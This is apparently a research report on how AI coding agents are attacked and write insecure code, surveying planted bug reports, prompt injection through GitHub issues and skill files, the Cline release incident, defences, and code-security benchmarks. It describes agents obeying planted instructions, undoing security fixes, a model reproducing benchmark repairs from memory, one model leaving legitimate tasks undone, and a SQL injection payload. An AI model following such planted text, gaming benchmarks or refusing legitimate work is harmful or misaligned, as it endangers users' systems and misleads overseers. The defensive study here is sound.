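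An attack counted as successful only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the project's tests and contained the type of flaw that the attacker wanted. The success rate is therefore the product of two others:

attack success rate = share of patches that pass the tests × share of those that contain the flaw

The attack succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-Agent framework, in 56.3% of cases. The model fixed 91.5% of the bugs, and 61.5% of those fixes contained the flaw. Without an attack, between 0% and 6% of the correct patches had any of the four types of flaw studied.

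Success depended heavily on the type of flaw. Attacks meant to expose private information succeeded in 15.0–56.3% of cases across the twelve combinations. Attacks meant to introduce SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database, succeeded in at most 2.8% of cases in any combination. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents have learned to avoid code known to be dangerous, whereas recording extra information looks like helpful debugging.

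These figures are weaker evidence than those from MOSAIC-Bench. Qwen3-Coder, one of the four AI models under test, read the patches and judged which ones contained a flaw. A password in a log file is bad practice, but only an attacker who can read the log can use it. Peng and colleagues also limited the test to bugs that each agent could fix without interference, so the rates would be lower across all bugs.

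Giving the agent a general instruction to write secure code helped only a little. It lowered the success rate of the information exposure attack from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder.

Watching the agent's actions may not help much either. In another experiment, the researchers replayed the harmless steps an agent had taken on a clean bug report and inserted the misleading advice only into the text the model read before writing the patch. Kimi K2 still added the flaw in 47.5% of cases. Peng and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, which they did not examine directly. A simpler description is that the bad advice was still in the model's input when it wrote the code. Either way, a monitor would have had to read the patch to catch the flaw, because there was nothing unusual in the files the agent opened or the commands it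 ran.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested attacks against more defences. They wrote 51 malicious bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django, and gave them to SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen reports were meant only to waste the project's time and money. Of the 38 meant to weaken security, 33 (87%) succeeded.

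The most worrying reports were designed to make the agent undo the project's fix for a published vulnerability, and 13 of 14 succeeded. Suppose the online shop has fixed its invoice function by adding an ownership check, and someone then files a report that the check locks out legitimate customers. Security fixes do sometimes break things, so the report might be true, and a filter that blocked all such reports would also block reports of real bugs.

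The researchers tried filters on the incoming reports and several checks on the patches.

| Defence | Attacks it flagged, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4, filters for harmful content | 0 |
| Prompt Guard, two small filters for prompt injection | 3 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini with instructions written for the study | 24 |
| The project's own tests | 12 failed outright |
| CodeQL, a static analysis tool | 0 |
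| GitHub Copilot's review comments | 30 |

The standard filters did badly because they look for hateful, dangerous or manipulative language, and a bug report contains none of it. Copilot's count of 30 overstates how well it would work in practice, because it presented only one of its security comments with high confidence. A person would have had to read through the others and realise that one of them described an attack. Combining o4-mini with Copilot's comments stopped 35 of the 51 attacks. Using every filter raised this to 37 but also increased the false alarms.

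The attacker spends far less than the project. Generating a malicious report cost about $0.0003, while having the agent work on it cost the project about $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much. A project can change this by letting its repair agent work only on reports that a maintainer has approved or that come from trusted contributors. A developer and a security specialist who read the reports found them plausible at first, but thought closer human review could have stopped most of them. Projects could also require a person's approval before the agent undoes a security fix.

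### Instructions aimed at the agent itself

The attacks described so far result in bad code, but in others the planted text tries to make the agent do something on the machine where it is working. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested this on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, running GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The malicious instructions were placed in issues (the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub) or in accompanying material such as comments and PDF files. In 66.5% of cases, the instructions got past every guardrail in the product and the agent carried out the unsafe action.

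The language models did nearly all the blocking. The surrounding software, which controls what the agent may do and when it has to ask for permission, added little. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models and tended to block the actions with the most serious consequences. Safety training therefore helps on route B, at least when the planted instruction asks for something that looks dangerous in itself. But a team that changes the model in its coding tool may lose most of its protection without changing any setting.

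The 66.5% figure looks more precise than it is. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that it represents 2,776 of 4,176 runs, but that the researchers created all the malicious issues by varying six real ones from two Python projects. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle issues from other projects, and Promptfoo warns against using them to rank vendors.

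Promptfoo recommends treating everything in an issue as data and keeping it separate from what the user has authorised. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug has not agreed to install whatever the bug report proposes. The software around the model could enforce this by asking for approval before the agent adds a package, changes a security setting or sets a program to start automatically. Each request should show the exact command and where it came from, so the user can see if a stranger suggested it.

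Add-on "skills" make it harder to separate instructions from data. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers download skills from public registries or copy them between projects. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so it can't treat them merely as data.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, took 471 commands from a library that security teams use to imitate real attacks, and had six language models disguise each one as a routine step in a skill file. The researchers gave two agents the harmless task of building a small web application in projects that each contained one of these files. The agents could run commands without asking for permission.

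Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash agreed to run the malicious command in about 96% of the completed runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72–74%. An agent recognised the danger and refused in only 112 of the 5,629 runs (1.99%). When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or gone straight to the web application. Those runs count as safe, but the agent might notice the command next time.

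Yang and colleagues measured whether the agents stated that they would run the command. They could confirm that a command ran in only one case, which they attributed to a two-minute time limit and a restrictive test environment. Qwen Code's rate is also uncertain because three AI judges put it at 22%, 72% and 95%, although their majority vote agreed well with a person who labelled a sample of the disputed runs. The study is strong evidence that these agents rarely question a skill, but much weaker evidence about how much damage would follow.

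Teams can handle skills like any other outside software, by having someone read each one before installing it and keeping a fixed copy that can't change unnoticed. Yang and colleagues point out that developers trust a skill as much as their own source code, but few companies check skills the way they check packages.

### What a sandbox contains

All these defences sometimes fail, so a team also has to limit what a misled agent can do. A sandbox does this, often by running the agent in a temporary copy of a computer that the system deletes after the task. Its protection depends on which files the agent can reach, which outside servers it can contact, and which passwords or access tokens it can read.

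A sandbox that doesn't restrict the third may protect very little. If the shop's agent works in a disposable environment that holds the customer database password, a planted instruction can still make the agent leak the password, and the attacker can use it after the environment is gone. Ten of the malicious reports in Przymus and colleagues' study exploited this kind of weakness. Each led the agent to write test code that could leak secrets or run an attacker's commands when the project's automated tests started, and all ten patches passed those tests. The environment that runs the tests therefore needs the same isolation as the agent.

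Least privilege is the principle of giving each program only the access its task requires. For the invoice ticket, the agent needs to read and edit the shop's code, run the tests with invented customers, and download packages from an approved source. It doesn't need real customer records or the ability to release a new version. A team that follows this principle can let the agent work without constant approval requests, because most mistakes it could make would be harmless.

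None of this would have changed the results of MOSAIC-Bench. The agents did nothing improper in their environments, and their pull requests contained the flaw along with the rest of the work.

### How often attackers try this

Laboratory tests measure what happens after an agent has read an attack. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often the attacks appear on GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. The sample included every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026. AI models sorted the results, and people then checked every remaining case.

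They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the 2,281 were projects' notes to their own agents, for example to stop two agents from starting the same task. Most of the others were rules for contributors' agents or instructions to AI reviewers about which language or format to use.

At the average rate, an agent that reads 10,000 items a year has about a one in 330 chance of encountering such an attack. But the attackers chose their targets deliberately. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects of six large technology companies, and Google's Gemini CLI project alone received four. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project used to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. Nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the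 project's configuration first.

In 19 attacks, the attackers tried to steal passwords or access tokens. In 16, they tried to make the agent do them a favour, and 11 of these came from one account and were meant to get agents to promote its projects. In the other eight, they tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance so that an issue would pass a security check. Attackers rarely tried to plant flaws in software, which was the main subject of the laboratory studies. In the clearest example, a user of a small game bot requested a new command that would also secretly award them a million points.

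The census counts only hidden text, so it would miss every attack written in plain sight, including the tickets in MOSAIC-Bench and most of Przymus and colleagues' bug reports. Nakibly and Babo therefore treat their counts as lower limits. Attacks that look like ordinary work could be much more common or almost non-existent, and nobody has a good way to count them.

Malicious skills appear to be more common. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills in public registries, or about one in 630. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an agent might read hundreds of issues for every skill a developer installs.

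Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none. Zero successes in 43 attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and each model had only one try at each attack. Even so, the contrast with the 66.5% in IssueTrojanBench is encouraging. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the attacks were also different, and many of the 43 openly demanded secrets. Small models are a natural choice for sorting every incoming issue because they are cheap, so the weakest model may be the most exposed to attacks.

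Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. It still returned no answer for six of them after the researchers removed the hidden text. *CodeIPI*, an open test from the UK's AI Security Institute, accounts for this by giving separate scores for resisting the planted instruction, finishing the programming task and detecting the attack.

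Removing the hidden text before the models read it stopped all the attacks in the replay. Removing all hidden text would also delete a project's own notes and settings, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, which means keeping hidden text from the project's members and its own bots and removing it from everyone else's posts. Checking the author also matters for the notes that agents leave one another. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can type the same words. They did not test whether the agents would have accepted a forged note.

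Automatic detection alone would give a poor estimate of the scale of the problem. Of the 1,019 items that the AI classifier still labelled as attacks after standard template text was removed, only 32 were real. The classifier also put 11 real attacks in another category. Safety classifiers in coding products have the same difficulty with rare attacks.

### The Cline release

One attack of this kind led to an unauthorised release of a popular coding tool. On 21 December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, set up an AI system to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. The system used Claude, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. According to Cline's post-mortem, it could also run shell commands, so a stranger could make it act on an instruction in an issue's title.

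On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen npm publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer, without asking the user. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the altered version stayed available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

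Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness in the issue-sorting system. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan said the tests used only a copy of Cline's repository.

Cline maintains that no malicious code reached its users. OpenClaw is a genuine product, so the claim is defensible, but the same token could have released something much worse. Least privilege kept Cline's source code intact, since the issue-sorting system ran in a temporary environment without permission to change it, but the publishing token didn't have the same protection.

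A model that refused the planted instruction would have prevented the theft, but Cline could have prevented it without relying on the model. As Nakibly and Babo point out, an agent that sorts issues needs to read them and add labels, but it doesn't need a shell. No job that a stranger can start should have access to valuable credentials. Version 12 of npm, released five months later, would have helped when users installed the altered package, because the package relied on an install script.

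Several vendors exclude attacks of this sort from their bug bounty programmes. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces their replies to a report of a related attack. Cursor's programme excludes prompt injections that involve asking the AI to run untrusted instructions. OpenAI's excludes problems with what a model reads or writes unless OpenAI can directly verify that they have a further security effect. OpenClaw replied that whoever installs a skill has chosen to trust it. Cline, two weeks after its own incident, said it would consider adding warnings or guardrails. For now, the teams that use these products have to do much of the work of limiting access and checking skills.

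## Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests

On route C, the online shop's developer asks for a sensible feature, and the coding agent builds it with a flaw that the developer doesn't notice. Almost every request to the agent is honest, so even a low failure rate could produce more flaws than the planted tickets and bug reports of route B.

### Why models write flawed code

Ordinary requests rarely mention security. Suppose a ticket says that customers should be able to look up an invoice by its number. It doesn't say that somebody might type something other than a number, and a developer who is thinking about the feature may not consider it either. The model can satisfy the ticket in several ways, and only some of them are safe. Here are two, in Python:

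```python
# Flawed
def find_invoice(db, number):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '{number}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Repaired
def find_invoice(db, number):
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (number,)).fetchall()
```

Both functions return the right invoice when a customer types 1042. The flawed one inserts the customer's text directly into the database command. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes "the number is x, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every invoice, so the function returns them all. This is SQL injection (CWE-89). In the repaired version, the question mark reserves a place for the value, and the database only compares that value with the invoice numbers.

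The shop's tests would probably pass either way, because tests mostly check that the software does what it should. An agent that keeps working until the tests pass gets plenty of feedback about function and very little about security. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes a bug in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. The compiler recorded an array's new length before it had copied the contents, which let a later safety check pass when it should have failed. The fix depended on the order of two lines, and every functional test in the project would still pass if someone swapped them back.

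Some flaws also depend on code that the model may not have seen. The repaired function above still gives any customer's invoice to anyone who supplies the number, which was the shop's original problem. Adding `AND customer_id = ?` to the query, with the customer's identity taken from the login session, would fix that. But the model can't tell from the function alone whether it needs the extra condition. The code that calls it might already check who owns the invoice, or only the shop's staff might use it.

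Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) uses this difference to explain why models avoid some flaws much better than others. Placeholders make a query safer wherever the data came from, so a model can learn to use them every time. Log injection, in which an attacker uses crafted input to forge entries in a program's log, is harder to avoid because the model has to identify which values users can control, and that may depend on code several files away.

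### Features that people once got wrong

SusVibes tests how agents handle ordinary requests in real projects. It is named after "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions with little supervision. Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) at the machine learning conference ICML. It has 186 tasks from 100 open-source repositories and covers 79 CWE types.

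Each task starts from a real vulnerability fix. The researchers take the version of the project just before the fix and remove the feature that contained the flaw. An AI agent then writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. The agent under test receives the project and this request, and its solution has to pass two sets of tests. One set checks that the feature works, and the other, which came with the original fix, checks that the flaw is absent. The researchers confirm that the flawed code passes only the functional tests and that the fixed code passes both sets.

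SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced working code for 57% of the tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%. Only 22 of its roughly 106 working solutions were secure, so 79.3% were insecure. This combination had the best functional score of the twelve tested. Across all twelve, the average share of secure solutions was below 10%.

One of the insecure solutions was for Django, where the agent had to write the function that compares a password with the stored version. Nothing in the request suggested that response time mattered. The agent's code returned immediately when an account had no usable password, which made the response measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames were real.

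SusVibes can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the researchers chose features that human programmers had built insecurely. The original human code would have scored zero on the security tests. The 79.3% also doesn't apply to agents' code in general, because most features don't contain a pitfall that an experienced team missed. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues try to make the comparison fairer with 105 C and C++ tasks that reconstruct the situations in which human developers introduced flaws.

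Models that were better at programming did not necessarily write more secure code in SusVibes. In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared two generations of Google's Gemini in Claude Code. The share of working solutions rose from 15.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34.5% with Gemini 3 Pro, but the share of secure solutions was 4.5% with both.

### Newer models on the same kind of task

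Results for newer models come from Endor Labs, a security company that runs commercial agents on 200 tasks from SusVibes. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* also advertises the company's own product as the security tool that coding agents are missing. The company therefore benefits from low scores, although the tasks came from university researchers, who have published them. Endor Labs excludes tasks whose security tests are so closely tied to the historical repair that an honest, correct solution would probably fail. Its percentages are consistent with 179 scored tasks.

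The first row of this table is the SusVibes researchers' own result, and the others are from Endor Labs.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
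| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security has improved a lot during 2026. In March, Opus 4.6 wrote working code for most of the tasks, but only about one working solution in eight was secure. By September, more than two in five of the best models' working solutions were secure. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure.

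Haynes, who writes for Endor Labs, compares merging an agent's work because the tests pass to flipping a coin. The comparison is fair for the SusVibes tasks, but a team's real work contains far fewer traps. Suppose a team merges 1,000 agent-written changes and 50 of them involve a trap like those in SusVibes. About 29 of those 50 would be insecure at the 57% rate of Fable 5.1's working solutions, and about 40 at the older rate of 79.3%.

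The software around the model matters almost as much as the choice of model. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reported a week after the first test that Fable 5 wrote secure code on 19.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Part of the gap comes from time limits, as fifteen of the Claude Code runs took longer than the 40 minutes allowed.

Small differences between rows mean little. Endor Labs at first gave Opus 4.6 in Cursor a security score of 7.8%, but its leaderboard later listed it at 11.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are only six tasks apart.

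The historical repairs are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, confirmed that the model had taken a shortcut on 38 of the 200 tasks, and in 33 of these it had reproduced a repair from memory. For the Python library numpy, it wrote 34 lines identical to the real repair, including the comments. In another task, its code cited a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the project or the request. Endor Labs excludes confirmed cases from its scores, but it may miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a repair and writes the code differently. Some of the improvement since the spring could therefore come from memory, which wouldn't help with a new feature in the shop's own code because there would be no published repair to remember.

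### Completing a single function

Since 2025, Veracode has tested more than 100 models on 80 much smaller tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment that describes what the missing part should do. Veracode gives the model no security instructions, then runs its own static analysis product on the completed function.

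In the July 2026 edition, 11 recent models produced a known flaw in about 44% of tasks, hardly better than the 45% in the first report a year earlier. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) had also found almost no change. Models specialised for programming did no better than general ones.

Veracode (2026) announced on 29 October that the average pass rate had risen from 56% to 62%, which means that 38% of tasks still produced a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared first place at 73%. Veracode called this a record, up from 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025). One task out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so 72% and 73% are practically the same. The average also covers different models each time (18 in October), so part of the rise may come from the choice of models.

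It is harder to tell which flaws the models have learned to avoid. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) lists pass rates by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

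Vonk concludes that the progress is mostly in preventing cross-site scripting, where modern web frameworks offer a standard safe method, and that models have not improved at following data through a program. But Vonk noticed that the four October rates average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%, and found no explanation in Veracode's post.

The most likely explanation is that the two sets of figures cover different models. The July headline of 56% is exactly the average of the 11 newest models' scores, while the charts by type of flaw include models released over several years. If so, including the older models hides most of the newer ones' improvement. With equal numbers of tasks for each type, a model that passed every task on cryptography and SQL injection but failed all the others would score only 50%. To reach 73%, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol must have passed at least 46% of the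 cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined. The best models may therefore have improved much more on these two harder types of flaw than the table suggests, though the published figures don't show which of the two improved.

### Why the failure rates differ

The best models in Veracode's test fail about a quarter of the tasks. In Endor Labs' test, even the best agents fail to produce working, secure code for more than 60% of the tasks, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

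| | Veracode | SusVibes and Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fill a gap in one function | Rebuild a feature in a real Python project |
| Size | A few lines | About 175 changed lines on average |
| Flaws covered | 4 types | 77–79 types |
| What decides the result | Veracode's own scanner | Functional tests and the tests from a historical repair |
| Does the code have to work? | It only has to compile | Yes |
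| Security reminder | None | A general one |

A real feature gives the agent many more chances to make a mistake, and some of the possible mistakes are obscure, such as those involving Django's response times. Veracode limited its test to flaws that its scanner can detect accurately, which tends to exclude obscure ones. The test also counts a function as secure if it is harmless only because it doesn't work, though Veracode found this to be extremely rare in a small sample it checked.

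Veracode's test is harder than everyday programming in one respect, because the model sees only a single function and can't look up where the data comes from. On half the tasks, it has to guess whether a value needs cleaning. A coding agent working in the shop's repository could search for the answer. Agents may not do so, but the 12% pass rate for log injection could still understate how well they do in practice.

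Veracode sells the scanner that produces its results and recommends more scanning. This is a reason to be wary of the strongest claims, especially those about code that companies ship, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Neither benchmark measures how much ordinary AI-written code is flawed, because every task in both was designed to have an insecure solution.

### Asking for secure code

A general reminder to pay attention to security is not enough to make agents write secure code. The agents in SusVibes already receive one, and their scores are still low. In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues also tried two more specific methods with SWE-Agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent chose the relevant types of flaw from a list before it began. In the other, the researchers told it exactly which type to avoid.

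| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Agent chooses the likely flaws first | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Researchers name the flaw | 56.0% | 10.5% |

Both methods made some insecure solutions secure, but they also broke solutions that had worked. In one task, the agent produced a correct and secure feature with the general reminder but failed with more security guidance. The 2026 results are slightly more favourable, with security gains of about three percentage points and functional losses of up to seven.

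The agent was also poor at predicting its own mistakes. It chose an average of 7.5 types of flaw per task, but for the working solutions that turned out insecure, its choices included only 61% of the correct types. Even when it knew the type, it had to work out where in the project the flaw could arise. These experiments used a 2025 model, and newer ones may make better use of such advice. Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, so Fable 5.1 also had a reminder when it scored 37.4%.

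Agents can also review their own code before they submit it. Veracode found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, passed 56% of tasks on average, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review. This is weak evidence, because reasoning models are also newer on average and may be better for other reasons. Self-review is also limited, because a model that didn't realise a value came from a user may miss this again when it rereads its code.

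Putting the security rule in the request itself would probably help more. A rule such as "Customers may open only their own invoices" gives the agent information about the shop that it might not find in the code, unlike "write secure code". The developer can also ask for a test of the rule, so that the agent gets feedback on it as it would on any other requirement. This works only for rules that someone thinks to state, and a product manager would probably not have thought to write one about how quickly Django rejects a password.

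### Whether models that refuse well write safer code

Training a model carefully to decline malicious requests does not guarantee that it will write secure code. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in the easier of Anthropic's launch tests, but in Claude Code the model wrote working, secure code for only 19.0% of Endor Labs' tasks, a middling result at the time.

Compagna also reports that Fable 5 did not refuse any of the 200 tasks. This is not evidence that its guardrails were weak, because the tasks gave it no reason to refuse. Compagna calls them "vulnerability-fixing tasks", but the agent receives an ordinary request to write part of a project and, as Haynes explains, never learns that there was a vulnerability.

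The lack of refusals is more informative about over-refusal. Compagna found no blocks or cybersecurity warnings in 200 tasks, even though the code involved passwords, encryption and other sensitive subjects. Fallback to a weaker model therefore doesn't explain the low score. The true rate of blocks or warnings on similar requests is probably below 1.5%. However, the test took place in the first days after the launch, and the classifier Anthropic added in July flagged more harmless programming work.

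Several Claude models don't show a consistent relationship either. Fable 5 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker far better than Opus 4.8 did, and it also wrote more secure code, scoring 19.0% in Claude Code to Opus 4.8's 14.5%. But Opus 5, which has narrower cybersecurity restrictions than Fable 5, scored higher than both, at 32.4%. A simpler explanation for the code scores is that the newer models are better programmers.

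Fable's design also suggests that refusals and code security are only loosely connected. Much of its protection comes from classifiers that can stop an answer but can't improve it. Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters, should write equally secure code on any task that doesn't trigger the classifiers. Anthropic could therefore make Fable refuse twice as often without changing the code it writes for honest requests.

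Safety training might have more influence, because it changes the model that writes the code. CrowdStrike, a company that sells security products, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. If the finding is right, words unrelated to a programming task can affect the security of the code. Training the model to avoid certain subjects may have affected the rest of its work, but a change in its output doesn't prove this. The restrictions also concerned politics, so the finding is only weak evidence about the effects of training a model to refuse requests for malware.

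Products from different companies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of refusal training. Researchers would need two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they refuse. They could make such a pair from an open-weight model, since people already remove refusals from these models. If both versions wrote equally secure code for the SusVibes tasks in the same agent software, researchers could conclude that refusal training probably has little effect on code security.

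### Flaws in real repositories

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that flaws in generated code do not necessarily make the finished software less secure, because developers may find and correct them during review. Measurements of code that people kept therefore complement the benchmarks.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, ran the scanner Semgrep on projects before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone.

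Unlike SusVibes, the comparison includes people, but it doesn't prove that the agents caused the whole difference. People may use vibe coding more for new web applications, where such flaws are common, or when they know too little to spot the flaws. Semgrep also misses many flaws and reports some that aren't real. The low rate for collaborative work suggests that an involved programmer can prevent most of the extra flaws, although programmers who work that way may also be more experienced.

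In another scan, Schreiber and Tippe's *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable type of flaw in 12.1% of them. A file can contain hundreds of lines, so this higher-sounding figure is compatible with a low rate per line. The share of everyday files in which a scanner finds a flaw is also far from the benchmark failure rates.

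### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The most serious evidence comes from flaws in released software that were important enough for a public warning. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts those that AI tools introduced. The university laboratory traces each one in four steps:

1. It collects public security advisories and looks for the commit that repaired each flaw.
2. It uses git blame, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from.
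3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or the email address of a bot.
4. A language model studies the repair and judges whether the AI-assisted commit really caused the flaw.

The project's page lists 78 "AI-linked CVEs" from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, of which 43 are critical or high in severity. A few have a GitHub advisory number but no CVE number. Many of the flaws are mistakes in ordinary features, like the shop's missing ownership check. In OpenClaw, the AI agent that the altered Cline release installed, one list of approved users accepted display names as well as fixed IDs, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to match an approved ID.

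The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Part of the rise probably comes from growing use of agents, but one project, OpenClaw, also had a large influence and accounts for five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's page. A burst of attention from security researchers can raise a project's count even if the quality of its code hasn't changed.

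The total is also certainly too low. The tracker searched 46,831 advisories but could trace a repair for only about 11,200 (24%). According to its description of the method, Vibe Security Radar can't cover closed-source software or detect tools that leave no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the laboratory calls an earlier total of 74 a lower bound. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. Because most traces of AI have disappeared from its history, the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20. If AI tools introduced all 300 flaws, the tracker found about one in fifteen.

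Errors in the other direction are also possible, because git blame can point to the wrong commit and the language model can misidentify the cause, but they probably matter less than the missing signatures.

Dividing 78 by the number of advisories would not give AI's share of new vulnerabilities, because AI also introduced an unknown number of the remaining flaws. The count also can't be used to rank the tools. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, but Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* explains that this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. A company could lower its tool's count by removing the signature, without making any code safer.

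The published total also ends just before the months when agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled, and flaws from that period may take a long time to be found. The Georgia Tech team is working on models that recognise AI-written code by its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. These could find many cases where the signature is missing, though style will be less certain evidence than a commit that names the tool.

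## Invented packages and harmful links in generated code

The online shop's agent has to name a package that produces PDFs for the invoice download. If the name is wrong, the installation may fail harmlessly, or it may put a stranger's program on the developer's machine. This is still route C, because the request was honest. But a malicious package can start stealing passwords within seconds, whereas most insecure code does no harm until an attacker finds the flaw.

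### From a name to running code

A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, is a program that fetches packages by name. When the agent runs `npm install` with a name, npm looks up that exact name in its registry, a public catalogue of packages, then chooses a version and downloads it with its dependencies. A Python package can contain a setup script that pip runs during installation, much as npm ran install scripts before version 12. The rest of the package's code runs when the shop's program loads it, with the same access to files and passwords as the program.

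Nothing in the installation process checks that a package's name belongs to the product the developer intended. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) calls this the "install gap". Churilov explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, the Python registry, and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes a project whose documentation included a command to run a tool that nobody had published. When a developer ran it, npm returned a "not found" error. If someone had registered the name, npm would have offered to install the package, and the prompt would not have shown whether it was genuine.

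Language models produce such names because they generate plausible text, and a plausible package name may not belong to a real package. An attacker can ask a model thousands of ordinary programming questions, note which of the suggested packages don't exist, and register those names before another user gets the same answer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker never has to contact the victim or the AI company. Collecting the names is also cheap. Churilov paid about $1,160 for nearly 200,000 answers from five models.

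### Requests for things that do not exist

If a developer asks for code that uses a nonexistent package, the right answer is that the package doesn't exist. A model that writes the code anyway has a different kind of refusal gap. Training it to decline malware wouldn't help, because the request is innocent and the error is about whether the package exists.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this gap. It includes 270 requests, in six programming languages, that nobody could satisfy. Some are for a package that was never published, and others are for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. Another 91 requests are nearly identical but solvable, and are included to catch models that refuse too much. The researchers tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns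 in training).

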